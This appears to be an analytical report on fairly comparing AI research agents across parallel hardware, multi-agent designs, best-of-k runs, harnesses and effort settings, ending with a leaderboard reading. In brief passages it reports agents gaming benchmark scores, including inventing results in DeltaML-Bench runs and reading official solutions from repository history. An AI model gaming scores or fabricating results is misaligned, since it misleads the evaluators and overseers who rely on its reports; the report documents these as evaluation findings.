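The assumption also conflicts with SkyPilot's other claim, that parallelism changed how the agent searched. SkyPilot says an agent with one GPU is limited to hill climbing, where it tries one change, keeps it if the loss falls, and moves on. With 16 GPUs, the agent ran grids of 10 to 13 experiments at a time. A grid of three weight-decay values and four learning rates, for example, shows whether the best learning rate depends on the weight decay. In one wave, the agent tested six model widths and found that the widest was best. SkyPilot suggests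 that a serial agent might have tried a slightly wider model, seen no gain and given up. That is plausible but speculative, because no such run took place. If it is right, the 72-hour estimate is wrong, because the serial agent would have missed the discovery.

The wider model also accounted for a fairly small part of the total gain. The first 200 or so experiments tested obvious settings, such as the amount of data per training step, and brought the loss down to 0.981, which was three quarters of the whole improvement. The next 220 experiments, which included the change in layer width, reduced the loss by another 0.004. A serial agent could have run the first 200 experiments' worth of tests in about 20 hours, and would probably have tried many of the same settings.

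Mixed hardware also complicates the comparison. Thirteen of the GPUs were H100s and three were faster H200s. Every experiment had five minutes, so the same recipe got more training on an H200 and scored about 0.005 better. The agent noticed this and began screening ideas on the H100s and retesting the best ones on the H200s. Its best score after 560 experiments came from an H200, so up to a sixth of the total improvement may be due to the faster chip. A serial agent with one H100 could not have matched that score even with the same recipe.

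### Grids and hill climbing

A serial agent's hill climbing may come more from its instructions than from the number of GPUs it has. Safdar and Saadeldin saw the same cautious, step-by-step search in their own serial agent. They attribute most of it to the agent's instruction to keep a change only if it beat the current best, and the rest to its caution after bold ideas failed and its reliance on familiar papers. Karpathy's autoresearch has the same rule. With different instructions, a serial agent could run a grid of 12 experiments one after another. On SkyPilot's task this would take 72 minutes, while a parallel agent could run the grid in one wave, so the grid is much less attractive to a serial agent. This is consistent with METR's informal impression that agents with asynchronous tools tried slightly more ambitious experiments.

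Parallel experiments can still show the effect of each change. Safdar and Saadeldin worked serially to keep those effects clear, but in a well-planned grid every variant starts from the same code and has its own score. The difficulty is finding out afterwards whether changes that each look good alone also work together.

Hill climbing can perform about as well as tree search. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks. All six used GPT-5.4 and the same code editor, and each could run 100 experiments per attempt. AI Scientist v2, which searches a tree of possible solutions, had the best average improvement, 0.193 on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible scores. Karpathy's autoresearch, the hill climber, averaged 0.192.

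Autoresearch did well on tasks where many small changes helped and got stuck on tasks where few small changes did. Zou and colleagues then built an agent that starts by hill climbing and explores several branches once progress stops, and it beat all six other agents. A parallel agent that searches more broadly may therefore have an advantage only on some tasks.

### One GPU and eight GPUs at equal GPU-hours

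*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, is the cleanest test of width. It tested a research system on 30 MLE-Bench competitions, with three runs of each. The system keeps a collection of candidate solutions. Whenever a worker is free, a program picks a solution, favouring those with high scores, and the worker tries to improve it or combine it with another. Each worker is an agent with its own GPU, so eight workers running for three hours use as many GPU-hours and agent-hours as one worker running for 24.

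The system's score is its average percentile among the human competitors. All the versions below used Gemini 3.0 Pro. In the version without sharing, each worker started from scratch after every submission, and the system kept the best solution.

| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Eight GPUs, no sharing | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Eight GPUs, shared solutions | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

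After 24 hours, the eight-GPU version with sharing was 15 points ahead of the one-GPU version, but it had used eight times as many GPU-hours. When each had used 24 GPU-hours, it was only 3.1 points ahead. Most of its lead after 24 hours therefore came from additional computing.

The remaining lead grew with the budget, to 5.2 points at 96 GPU-hours and 7.5 at 144. If parallel work only saved time, the two versions would have scored the same at every budget. The eight-GPU version began slightly behind, probably because it spent its first GPU-hours creating a varied set of starting solutions. It later benefited from that variety, since several workers could change the same solution in different ways before any of their results came back.

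The 3.1-point lead could easily be chance, because each average has a standard error of nearly four points. The 7.5-point lead is stronger evidence, although it comes from the same system and the same competitions. A single worker might also have done better with a less greedy rule for choosing solutions. The test cannot rule this out because it compares widths within only one search method.

Sharing mattered more than the number of GPUs alone. Without it, eight GPUs improved quickly at first but levelled off at about the score that one GPU eventually reached. After 72 hours the difference was 1.7 points, although the eight-GPU version had used 576 GPU-hours and the one-GPU version 72. With sharing, the same eight GPUs scored 10.8 points higher.

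Hambardzumyan and colleagues also fitted a formula to runs with one, two, four and eight workers. For a budget of *C* GPU-hours, the best number of workers is roughly

*N* = √(0.54 × *C*).

The formula puts the best number of workers at four for 24 GPU-hours and ten for 192, although the experiments never used more than eight. Doubling the budget multiplies that number by about 1.4, and the rest of the increase allows a longer run. The formula applies to the paper's own system, whose workers never wait for one another, and the paper does not claim it holds for other designs. There is no reason to expect it to hold for a single agent that plans every batch itself.

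Running jobs in parallel can also hurt results, as it did when Garikaparthi and colleagues gave their GPT-5 agent a tool for parallel jobs. Whether parallel work improves research therefore depends on how well the agent or its harness manages the extra jobs.

### Several agents thinking at once

Parallelism can also mean adding agents without adding GPUs. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (Shen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of organising agents on a smaller version of the autoresearch task. A single agent proposed one change per round. In the subagent system, three workers each proposed a change, and a coordinator tried to merge them if more than one reduced the loss. In the agent team, three specialists took turns editing one script, with six turns in all before training began.

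Each training job was limited to 300 seconds in one experiment and 600 in another, not counting reasoning time. All the jobs ran one after another on a single GPU, so the comparison tests how agents divide the thinking, not the effect of running experiments simultaneously.

With 300-second trainings, the subagents made seven improvements in 50 rounds and the team made three. The single agent improved at first and then levelled off. But the subagents could use more computing in the same number of rounds. Their three workers could run up to 150 trainings, plus a few for merged versions, whereas the team needed about 50, plus any repeats after a crash. If they used all 150, the subagents had about three times the team's training time and made slightly fewer improvements per training. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) warns more generally that an apparent gain from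 how agents are organised can come from more search instead.

Shen and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off between stability and deliberation. The subagents' code crashed least often, and one worker's failure did not stop the others. The team's scripts broke more easily because each specialist edited code that the others had already changed, so their mistakes accumulated. But the team made more complex changes. One successful edit altered the attention pattern, the learning-rate schedule and the size of an embedding table together.

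The subagents' changes were much less varied. Over several rounds they kept shrinking the same part of the network, from four times the model's basic width to 0.75 times. SkyPilot argues that parallel search helps an agent avoid such narrow tuning, but here it happened even with three subagents proposing changes independently. The agents used GLM-4.6V and GLM-4.7, which are weaker than the best current models, so newer subagents might propose more varied ideas.

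*AutoScientists* makes a better-controlled comparison because it counts experiments instead of rounds or hours. On the autoresearch task, its team of three analysts and six experimenters reached a loss of about 0.978 after 34 experiments, while a single agent needed 65. When both started from a recipe the team had already improved, the team accepted seven more improvements in 93 experiments and the single agent accepted none in 100. The single agent never proposed the first of those seven changes.

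On a protein-prediction task, the team averaged 0.838 and the single agent 0.809 over three runs each, with the same number of experiments per run. The team's research was therefore different, and better per experiment. But its agents also criticised one another's proposals before running them, kept a list of failed ideas and used more tokens. Much of the benefit depended on communication, as in AIRA2. When the agents stopped sharing results and comments, their best loss on the autoresearch task was 0.983 instead of 0.978.

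Width can also mean several searches in one turn. In *CHART*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a 30-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching the web. Both could make up to 25 searches, one with a single search per turn for up to 25 turns, and the other with up to five searches in each of five turns. They made almost the same number of searches on average, 10.9 and 10.5.

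The parallel version answered 51.3% of the questions correctly, 4.0 points more than the serial one, and took 2.5 turns instead of 10.9. It used 40% as many input tokens, since the serial version reprocessed its growing history at every turn. The saving in turns is clear, but the difference in accuracy is only six questions out of 150, with one attempt at each, so it may be chance. The agents were also trained to search and were not carrying out research. An agent can look up two independent facts at once and lose little feedback, whereas a research experiment often depends on the result of the last one.

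### Three laboratories instead of one

*AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) tested whether groups of agents make faster progress when they can read one another's papers. Each group, called a "laboratory", reviewed earlier work, ran experiments and wrote a paper. Its goal was to find prompting methods that helped GPT-4o mini solve more of a set of 500 mathematics problems, of which it solved 70.2% without help.

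| | One laboratory | Three laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 40 | 120 |
| Model cost | $92.0 | $279.6 |
| Time until the last paper | 50.6 h | 64.0 h |
| Best accuracy | 78.2% | 79.8% |

The three laboratories cost three times as much and found a method that solved eight more problems. Schmidgall and Moor present this as a trade-off between speed and computing cost, partly because the laboratories sometimes independently tested the same idea. They did not compare the setups at equal total computing, so the higher accuracy could come from the extra 80 papers. The 79.8% is also the best result from the three laboratories, which averaged 78.7%, compared with 77.4% for three other laboratories that worked alone.

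The gain in speed is clearer. The collaborating laboratories reached 76.2% after seven papers, whereas the single laboratory needed 23. The chart's scale suggests this means seven papers from each laboratory, or about 21 in all. If so, both needed almost the same amount of research to reach 76.2%, and working in parallel mostly saved time. At the average of 1.36 hours per paper, the three laboratories would have taken about 10 hours and the single laboratory about 31.

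Schmidgall and Moor also ran a laboratory that could not read its own earlier papers. It stopped improving after about ten of its 40 papers, at just under 74%. A laboratory that could read and build on its earlier papers reached 78.2% after 40.

### Independent runs and best-of-*k*

The simplest way to use more machines is to launch *k* independent runs and report the best result, called best-of-*k*. METR scored agents this way in RE-Bench, its 2024 benchmark of seven machine-learning research tasks, and gave agents and human experts the same total number of hours. With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts, but with 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the top agent. Those agents used 2024 models, so the ranking is out of date, but best-of-*k* scores are still common.

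Each expert worked for eight hours, so the 32-hour score was the best of four people's results. METR likewise divided the agents' hours among separate attempts. We therefore can't tell from the experts' lead how well an agent or a person would have done in 32 continuous hours.

One long attempt can be better or worse than several short ones with the same total. Suppose a good recipe needs eight steps, each of which takes two hours and builds on the last. A 32-hour attempt has time for all eight, while sixteen two-hour attempts each finish only the first. Now suppose instead that success depends on the initial idea, that one attempt in ten starts with a good one, and that an agent never changes direction. A single 32-hour attempt succeeds 10% of the time. The chance that at least one of sixteen short attempts succeeds is

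1 − 0.9¹⁶ = 81%.

The sixteen attempts can also run at once on sixteen machines and finish in two hours. A chart with total machine-hours on its axis would show them at hour 32, the same position on that axis as the long attempt.

Real agents show both patterns. *SEAR* (2026), a study of agents that develop robot controllers, compared one long session with the best of three attempts that each had a third of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did better with the three short attempts. The comparison did not hold computing equal, because each new attempt had its own allowance of submissions and could use a different number of tokens and simulation steps. When each attempt had the full time, which tripled the total budget, repeating helped every model.

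*ROAR* (2026) used records of past runs to estimate the effect of dividing a budget of 50 iterations among several attempts. On a shape-packing problem, stopping some attempts early and starting again raised the final score by 18.9 points (95% confidence interval 11.6 to 25.6). The later attempts were simulated, as in SkyPilot's test, but simulation is much easier to justify here because independent attempts do not affect one another, so a recorded attempt can replace a new one. The best time to stop varied widely, even between systems working on the same problem, so no single attempt length is fair to every agent.

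Attempts that build on earlier ones often achieve more than independent attempts for the same money. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared two simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate system that evolves programs, on nine problems with a budget of $20 per problem. The method that made independent attempts matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the method whose attempts could draw on earlier ones matched or beat it on six.

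Best-of-*k* also depends on how much the attempts differ. Garikaparthi and colleagues found that their agents kept proposing nearly the same idea under different names. In more than 20 runs on one task, teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones, every method followed the same template. Even so, keeping the best of three runs almost doubled the main agent's average score across the five tasks, from 39% to 76% of the original papers' results. Many single runs had failed outright, so the repeats mostly protected against failure and did little to produce different ideas.

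## Whether the harness and effort setting belong to the agent

Garikaparthi and colleagues' GPT-5 agent did worse when given a tool for running jobs in the background. The tool was part of the harness and the model stayed the same, but a chart labelled only with model names would make GPT-5 look weaker. Changing the effort setting can also move a model's curve without changing the model. Experimenters therefore have to decide whether the harness and effort setting are conditions to hold equal, like hardware, or parts of the agent under test.

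### Common and native harnesses

A common harness gives every model the same tools, instructions, and rules for shortening its history and ending a run. This makes it easier to attribute a difference in results to the models, which is why Bespoke Labs ran them all in Terminus 2.

The same harness can still suit one model better than another. Before each new experiment, Terminus 2 replaces the agent's earlier conversation with a summary. A model that refers back to its earlier reasoning could lose more from this than one that keeps good notes in files. In preliminary measurements by METR (2026), Opus 4.5 did better in a simple loop of actions and results, while GPT-5 did better in Triframe, a harness in which several subagents propose actions and others rate them. Using either as the common harness would probably favour one of the two models.

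Developers often train a model to work in a particular harness, and the model can become dependent on it. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost as much as 29 percentage points when run in another. Running each model in its native harness avoids this handicap and tests the product that customers use.

However, a native harness may not be designed for days of unattended research. METR points out that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and check on the work as it goes. In METR's tests, GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering more help, even though no user was present. Claude Code similarly stopped to ask for direction in Prime Intellect's May experiment.

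METR measured how long a task Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 could complete in different harnesses, and neither model did clearly better in its developer's harness than in METR's. When METR repeatedly resampled its results at random to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code beat METR's simple loop for Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat METR's Triframe for GPT-5 in 14.5%.

A team choosing an agent should test each model in the harness it would use at work. That comparison cannot show whether the winner's lead comes from the model or from the software around it. Anyone who claims that models themselves are getting better at research has to separate the two effects.

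### Research tasks in more than one harness

Bespoke Labs checked whether its choice of Terminus 2 had affected its ranking. It compared Terminus 2, Claude Code and Codex using Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on five of its 29 tasks, for 12 hours instead of 24. Average rewards differed slightly between harnesses, but the order of the two models stayed the same. This is weak evidence, because with only two models the order could easily stay the same by chance.

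A larger test gave a similar result. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 36 research and engineering tasks with time limits of two to 12 hours. It ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code three times per task in Claude Code, in each model's native harness, and in OpenCode, an open-source harness that works with many models. Opus ran in only two harnesses because Claude Code is its native one. The three models ranked in the same order throughout.

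Kimi's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.055 higher in its own harness and 0.046 higher in OpenCode than in Claude Code. GPT-5.5's was higher by 0.019 and 0.014, respectively. These differences are smaller than Opus's lead of 0.076 over GPT-5.5 in Claude Code, but they could matter when comparing models with closer scores, such as GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were within 0.029 of one another in the main results. The best of three runs changed less than the average, by at most 0.035 for any model, so a best-of-*k* chart can hide an effect that someone with a single run would notice.

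*Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared Prime Intellect's own harness, also called Prime Agent, with an alternative for each of three models on the NanoGPT optimizer task. Across 18 runs, the harness made little difference to the final records compared with the variation between runs, but it did change how the agents worked. Prime Agent gives the model a Python session that stays open throughout the run, and models used it to test ideas on small simulations before starting a full training run. DeepSeek V4 Pro did this about six times as often per training run in Prime Agent as in Claude Code.

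The effects were much larger on two other benchmarks. In *DeltaML-Bench*, Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney (2026) gave agents the code and data from 48 machine-learning papers and asked them to beat each paper's published result. They compared Modular, a fairly simple harness adapted from METR's, with their own harness, ARG, which searches a tree of possible solutions, keeps the promising ones and analyses failures before trying again. The table gives the share of runs that beat the published result.

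| Runs per task | Model | Modular | ARG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four runs of 6 hours | GPT-5 | 9.4% | 33.9% |
| Four runs of 6 hours | Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.5% | 30.2% |
| Two runs of 12 hours | GPT-5 | 15.6% | 49.0% |
| Two runs of 12 hours | Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.9% | 19.8% |

Under both allocations, Claude was ahead with Modular and GPT-5 was ahead with ARG. GPT-5's gain with ARG did not come from using more resources. In the six-hour runs, it used 10.3 million tokens with ARG, compared with 11.2 million with Modular, and finished in an average of 2.4 hours instead of 4.2.

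The rise from 33.9% to 49.0% came instead from changing the allocation, since the harness stayed the same. Longer runs succeeded more often, but GPT-5 had half as many attempts, and the share of tasks it solved at least once fell from 62.5% to 56.2%.

Moukpe and colleagues built ARG but did not test which of its parts mattered. Their checks flagged a third of Claude's six-hour Modular runs, but none of its ARG runs, for gaming the score, for example by inventing results. The harness may therefore have affected both whether the agent did the research and how well it did it.

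In the other benchmark, *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), agents have ten hours and one H100 GPU to improve a small language model. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7 in Codex but only 7.7 in OpenCode, barely above the 7.5 scored by the untrained models. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 18.1 in its native harness to 14.9 in OpenCode, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 17.1 in Claude Code and 17.3 in OpenCode. The three models' order reverses in OpenCode, but their native scores are too close to establish an order, given how much repeated runs varied, and each OpenCode score comes from one run. Still, GPT-5.1 Codex Max's 12-point drop is far larger than the 2.5-point spread between its native runs.

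These two benchmarks ran only 2025 models in more than one harness, while the tests that found small effects used newer models. But evidence from other kinds of work suggests that newer models still depend on the harness. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on 63 difficult command-line tasks. In the OpenHands harness, Claude solved 36 and GPT solved 31. In the PI harness, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. Models did not always score highest in their native harnesses. Claude scored highest in Claude Code on two of three benchmarks, and GPT never scored highest in Codex.

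Some apparent harness effects are chance. Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses and also repeated runs unchanged. On 45 hard programming tasks, the median share of tasks whose outcome changed was 13%, both when they switched harnesses and when they only repeated the run. With so few tasks, they would detect a true difference of a dozen points only about half the time. Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could therefore easily be luck, but its 19-task deficit in PI is much harder to explain that way. Liu and Han also found a few large effects, in both directions, for particular pairings of model and harness. OpenCode was 14 points ahead of a rival harness with one model and 8 to 9 points behind with another.

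On this evidence, changing the harness usually changes research scores by less than the gap between a strong model and a weak one. Occasionally it changes them by much more, and an experimenter cannot know in advance which models it will affect.

### Harness failures and model failures

Karten and colleagues argue that a better harness prevents harness failures from being counted as the model's. They think a model should fail a test because the task is too hard, not because the harness lost its notes, blocked a useful action, miscounted its resources or ended the run too early. Prime Agent therefore saves each session so it can recover after a crash, prompts the model to continue until it meets a set condition, and includes subagents' spending in the total.

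Failures of this kind are common enough to affect scores. In Li, Zhou and colleagues' study, PI set no time limit on commands, and 34 runs were left waiting for a final command that never finished. OpenHands, which ends a run when the agent repeats the same failing action, ended 55 runs this way. In 48 of them, Kimi K3 had repeatedly sent an edit without the text to insert. On one task, OpenHands ended the run after Kimi had finished its design but before it had written any code. The same design passed in two other harnesses.

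It isn't clear whether to attribute that failure to Kimi or to OpenHands. Kimi made a small mistake, and the way OpenHands handled it led to a score of zero. A harness that tolerated such mistakes would raise Kimi's score, but it would also remove a real difference between Kimi and a model that sends its edits correctly the first time. No harness can completely separate model failures from harness failures, because harnesses partly compensate for the model's weaknesses.

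How a harness manages the model's context matters more as runs get longer. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) changed only how one harness shortened old results and responded when work stalled. With a context of only 20,480 tokens, these changes raised the number of programming tasks solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. Current models have much larger contexts, but an agent that works for days can fill those too.

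The evidence that Prime Agent itself solves the problem is weaker, and it comes from Karten and colleagues, who built it. They report their largest gain, from 30% to 95.5%, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent has to discover. The 30% is a published external result, which they used because their own runs in native harnesses scored lower. They acknowledge that the comparison does not isolate the effect of the harness.

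Another of their comparisons changed within three weeks. In Prime Intellect's launch post, *Prime Agent*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.940 in Prime Agent and 0.500 in Codex on OOLONG, a test of combining information from a long text. In the later version of the paper, the Codex score was 0.900, which reduced Prime Agent's lead from 0.44 to 0.04.

A rival harness can score badly because the experimenters connected it poorly. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Builders know their own harness best, so they are more likely to make this mistake with somebody else's. Prime Intellect can reasonably claim to be neutral between models, since no model had been trained around Prime Agent at launch, but the harness's Python session may still be more familiar to some models than to others. Karten and colleagues suggest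 this as a reason DeepSeek used the session more heavily.

### What "max" means

"Max" is the top level of one company's scale, and each company decides what its levels do. *Parthenon Law* (2026), which tested agents on legal work, used xhigh as the top setting in Codex and max in Claude Code. For GLM-5.2, reasoning starts at "high". The scales also change over time. When Bespoke Labs tested Muse Spark 1.3, its highest setting was xhigh because max did not exist yet.

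Effort settings have no common unit. When the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* was compiled, "high" gave Anthropic's models 4,096 reasoning tokens, while OpenAI did not disclose the allowance for each of its levels. Li, Zhou and colleagues note that the same label may not mean the same amount of reasoning in two harnesses, even with the same model.

Switching between the same two named effort settings also has different effects on different models. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) measured costs on command-line tasks that a model solved at every effort level. Going from low to xhigh multiplied the cost by 2.51 for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 3.04 for Claude Sonnet 5.

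Higher effort does not always improve results. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard covers 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, including 36 comparisons of the same model, harness and benchmark at two effort levels. Higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of the 36. The abstract's claim that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs is too strong, because those 21 include ties. The models are also from 2025, and the comparisons for Claude models were between high effort and no reasoning.

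Newer models benefit from higher effort more often, but not reliably. Sun and colleagues found that models at higher effort often solved more tasks overall but failed some they had solved at lower effort. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to xhigh, it solved five command-line tasks it had previously failed and failed eight it had previously solved, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. Each task had only one run at each setting, and repeated runs on another benchmark suggested that chance could explain such reversals. On PostTrainBench, which is closer to research, GPT-5.3 Codex averaged 13.8 at medium effort and 17.8 at high, though its scores at high effort varied widely.

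More reasoning may do little to help an agent decide what to try next, which is one of the most important decisions in research. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested models on choices between directions in long projects, where the evidence that settles the choice often appears only in later work. Going from the lowest to the highest effort setting changed GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by −0.2 points and GPT-5.6 Luna's by +2.2. An agent may learn more by running a quick experiment than by thinking longer about which one to run.

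Effort also changes how an agent approaches a task. In one set of programming tasks, the repository's history contained the official solution, which GPT-5.6 Sol read in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. Some of the apparent gain from effort may therefore have come from finding the answer instead of working it out. A high-effort agent might gain in the same way in a public contest where agents can read other people's submissions.

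Using the same effort label for two companies' agents therefore does not equalize their effort. Experimenters can instead give both agents the same money, tokens or hours, and treat the effort setting as part of each agent. The effort label then belongs beside the model's name on the chart, particularly where a leaderboard mixes settings, as Prime Intellect's does.

### Reasoning time and experiments per day

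Under a time limit, the main cost of higher effort is fewer experiments. If an agent works serially and needs *d* minutes for each decision and *e* minutes for each experiment, then

experiments per day = 1,440 / (*d* + *e*).

Suppose higher effort triples the decision time from 2 to 6 minutes. The loss depends mostly on how long the experiments take.

| Length of one experiment | Per day, 2-minute decisions | Per day, 6-minute decisions | Reduction |
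|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 206 | 131 | 36% |
| 20 minutes | 65 | 55 | 15% |
| 2.5 hours | 9.5 | 9.2 | 3% |

A training run in Karpathy's autoresearch lasts five minutes, and a typical job in Safdar and Saadeldin's study takes two and a half hours. To break even on the five-minute task, the agent would have to reach the same result with 36% fewer experiments. On the longest task, it would need to save only about one experiment in forty.

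The loss is smaller for an agent that keeps other experiments running while it reasons. If its GPUs are always busy, slower decisions do not reduce the number of experiments, though the agent may have to queue more of them before it has seen the latest results. Higher effort can also increase the number of decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 14.7 model calls at low effort and 28.4 at xhigh on the programming tasks it solved at every effort level, partly because agents check their work more at higher settings.

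Time pressure is most obvious when the environment does not wait for the agent. *LOLPlay* (2026) tested models on parts of the video game League of Legends in real time. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 36 tasks at low effort, nine at medium and six at high. No model completed more tasks at high effort than at low. Slow responses are a likely reason, but the test does not isolate their effect.

The budget can change which effort setting looks best, because extra reasoning counts against a limit on dollars or time but not against one on GPU-hours or experiments. Comparing one agent at max effort under a GPU-hour limit with another at medium effort under a time limit would mix the effects of the setting and the budget.

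### Harness versions and release dates

Charts of AI progress often plot each model's score against its release date. If experimenters test each model with the harness available at the time, the curve combines improvements in models and harnesses. Suppose an old model in an old harness scores 20, and a new model in a new harness scores 45. On the chart, the 25-point gain appears to come entirely from the model.

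If an agent scores 20 with its old model and harness and 45 with new ones, testing the old model in the new harness helps separate the effects of the two changes. If that combination scores 30, the new harness added 10 points and the new model added the other 15, assuming the harness changed first. Testing the new model in the old harness completes the four combinations and shows whether the split depends on that order.

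| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20 | 30 |
| New model | 28 | 45 |

If the model changes first, it adds only 8 points and the harness adds 17. Both accounts are correct, because the new harness helps the new model more than it helped the old one. The difference is the interaction:

interaction = (45 − 28) − (30 − 20) = 7.

These 7 points come from the combination, and there is no single right way to divide them between the model and the harness. Detecting them requires the score of 28, because the other three scores are consistent with other values in its place. If that score were 35, the interaction would be zero and the new model would add 15 points in either harness. If it were 15, the new model would be worse than the old one in the old harness.

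The effect of a harness can vary between models by more than the models themselves differ. In DeltaML-Bench's six-hour runs, switching from the Modular harness to ARG raised GPT-5's success rate by 24.5 points and Claude's by 5.7, a difference of 18.8 points. Claude led GPT-5 by 15.1 points in Modular but trailed it by 3.7 in ARG.

The fourth combination is often impossible to test later. When METR (2026) changed its tasks and moved to new evaluation software, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and some would have needed significant changes to the harness. Even a model still available under its old name may have changed. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard found that some providers replace a model's weights without notice.

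A newer harness is not necessarily better, so experimenters cannot assume that old models are always at a disadvantage. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) tested 35 releases of Qwen Code, a coding harness, with the same model. Token use nearly doubled between early and late releases, while the success rate fluctuated without improving overall. On a chart of cost against date, the model would seem to have become much more expensive to use.

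A single correction also cannot work for every model. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. On one measure of success, weaker models' scores varied more between harnesses (the correlation between a model's average score and its variation was −0.73). This pattern disappeared on another measure, the share of tasks with full marks (+0.16).

New effort levels distort these curves in the same way. If a company adds a max setting when it releases a new model, and the chart always uses the highest setting available, the new point reflects changes in both the model and the amount of reasoning. Running the new model at the old top setting as well would separate the two effects, if the company has not changed what the old label means.

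## One leaderboard read at equal budgets

Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* ranks runs with different harnesses, effort settings and lengths together. It also lists the days, experiments and tokens each run used, so a reader can check whether the order of the models depends on the budget used to compare them.

### What differs between the rows

On 23 August 2026 the leaderboard had 20 rows covering 19 models. One model, GLM 5.3, had no accepted record yet. Each row gives the best run of one model in one harness. Every run used a node with eight H200 GPUs, followed the same rules and had no internet access.

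The rows use eight harnesses. Anthropic's models ran in Claude Code, as did DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.3, while OpenAI's ran in Codex. Two rows used high effort, nine xhigh and nine max. The models' training data also ends at different dates, so some may have been trained on optimizer papers that are missing from others' data.

The runs lasted between 0.6 and 8.7 days. Some rows were labeled "running", presumably because the run had not finished. Others were labeled "serial era", a term Prime Intellect doesn't explain on the leaderboard or in its article about the study. It may mark runs from before agents could run experiments, or perhaps subagents, in parallel. During the study, Prime Intellect changed how agents start subagents, in addition to its changes to restarts and goal detection. The label may refer to the subagent change, but this is an inference.

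Prime Intellect saw no major effect from the changes, although some models reacted differently to errors and restarts. The leaderboard doesn't show which runs came before which change.

Every agent had one node, so whatever "serial era" means, the runs cannot differ by as much as one GPU differs from eight. The 18 runs with a published experiment count averaged between 93 and 191 experiments a day, about a twofold range. Bakouch says one training takes 15 to 20 minutes, so a node running them one after another would complete 72 to 96 a day. Most agents did more than that, so they probably stopped many trainings early or used the node more efficiently by running several at once.

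### The ranking after 24 hours

The table ranks the top eleven runs by final record, where fewer steps are better. The last column gives each run's record and rank after 24 hours.

| Model and harness | Effort | Days | Experiments | Output tokens | Final record | Record at 24 h (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, Claude Code | high | 8.7 | 811 | 1.1M | 2,726 | 3,010 (1) |
| Opus 5, Claude Code | max | 2.9 | 292 | 0.69M | 2,920 | 3,045 (2) |
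| Kimi K3, Prime Agent | max | 3.6 | not given | 2.2M | 2,930 | 3,125 (5) |
| Kimi K3, Kimi Code | max | 5.1 | 713 | 1.4M | 2,974 | 3,135 (6) |
| Opus 4.8, Claude Code | max | 3.0 | 427 | 2.3M | 3,018 | 3,180 (10) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | xhigh | 6.1 | 963 | 2.2M | 3,042 | 3,160 (7=) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, Codex | xhigh | 3.4 | 509 | 4.6M | 3,058 | 3,100 (3) |
| Sonnet 5, Claude Code | max | 2.0 | 213 | 2.1M | 3,105 | 3,120 (4) |
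| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex | xhigh | 1.9 | 362 | 0.89M | 3,110 | 3,170 (9) |
| Grok 4.5, Grok CLI | xhigh | 2.7 | 399 | 0.39M | 3,120 | 3,160 (7=) |
| Qwen3.8 Max, Qwen Code | max | 1.9 | 312 | 0.63M | 3,120 | 3,225 (14) |

Fable 5 finished 194 steps ahead of Opus 5, but its run was three times as long. After 24 hours, it led by 35 steps. Ranking the runs at 24 hours instead of at the end moves Opus 4.8 from fifth to tenth, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro from seventh to third, and Sonnet 5 from eighth to fourth. The two rankings are still broadly similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.88 across the 17 runs that lasted at least a day (1 would mean the same order).

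A 24-hour comparison gives agents equal time, but it favours those that make quick early progress. Sol Pro was 80 steps ahead at 24 hours. Over the next two days Opus 4.8 cut another 162 steps, whereas Sol Pro cut only 42 in 2.4 days, so Opus 4.8 was at least 40 steps ahead by the end of day three.

The final records also allow some comparisons at longer equal times, because a run's record can only improve. Opus 5 had reached 2,920 steps when its run ended after 2.9 days. Besides Fable 5's, six runs lasted longer, and all six finished with worse records, so Opus 5 was ahead of them at 2.9 days.

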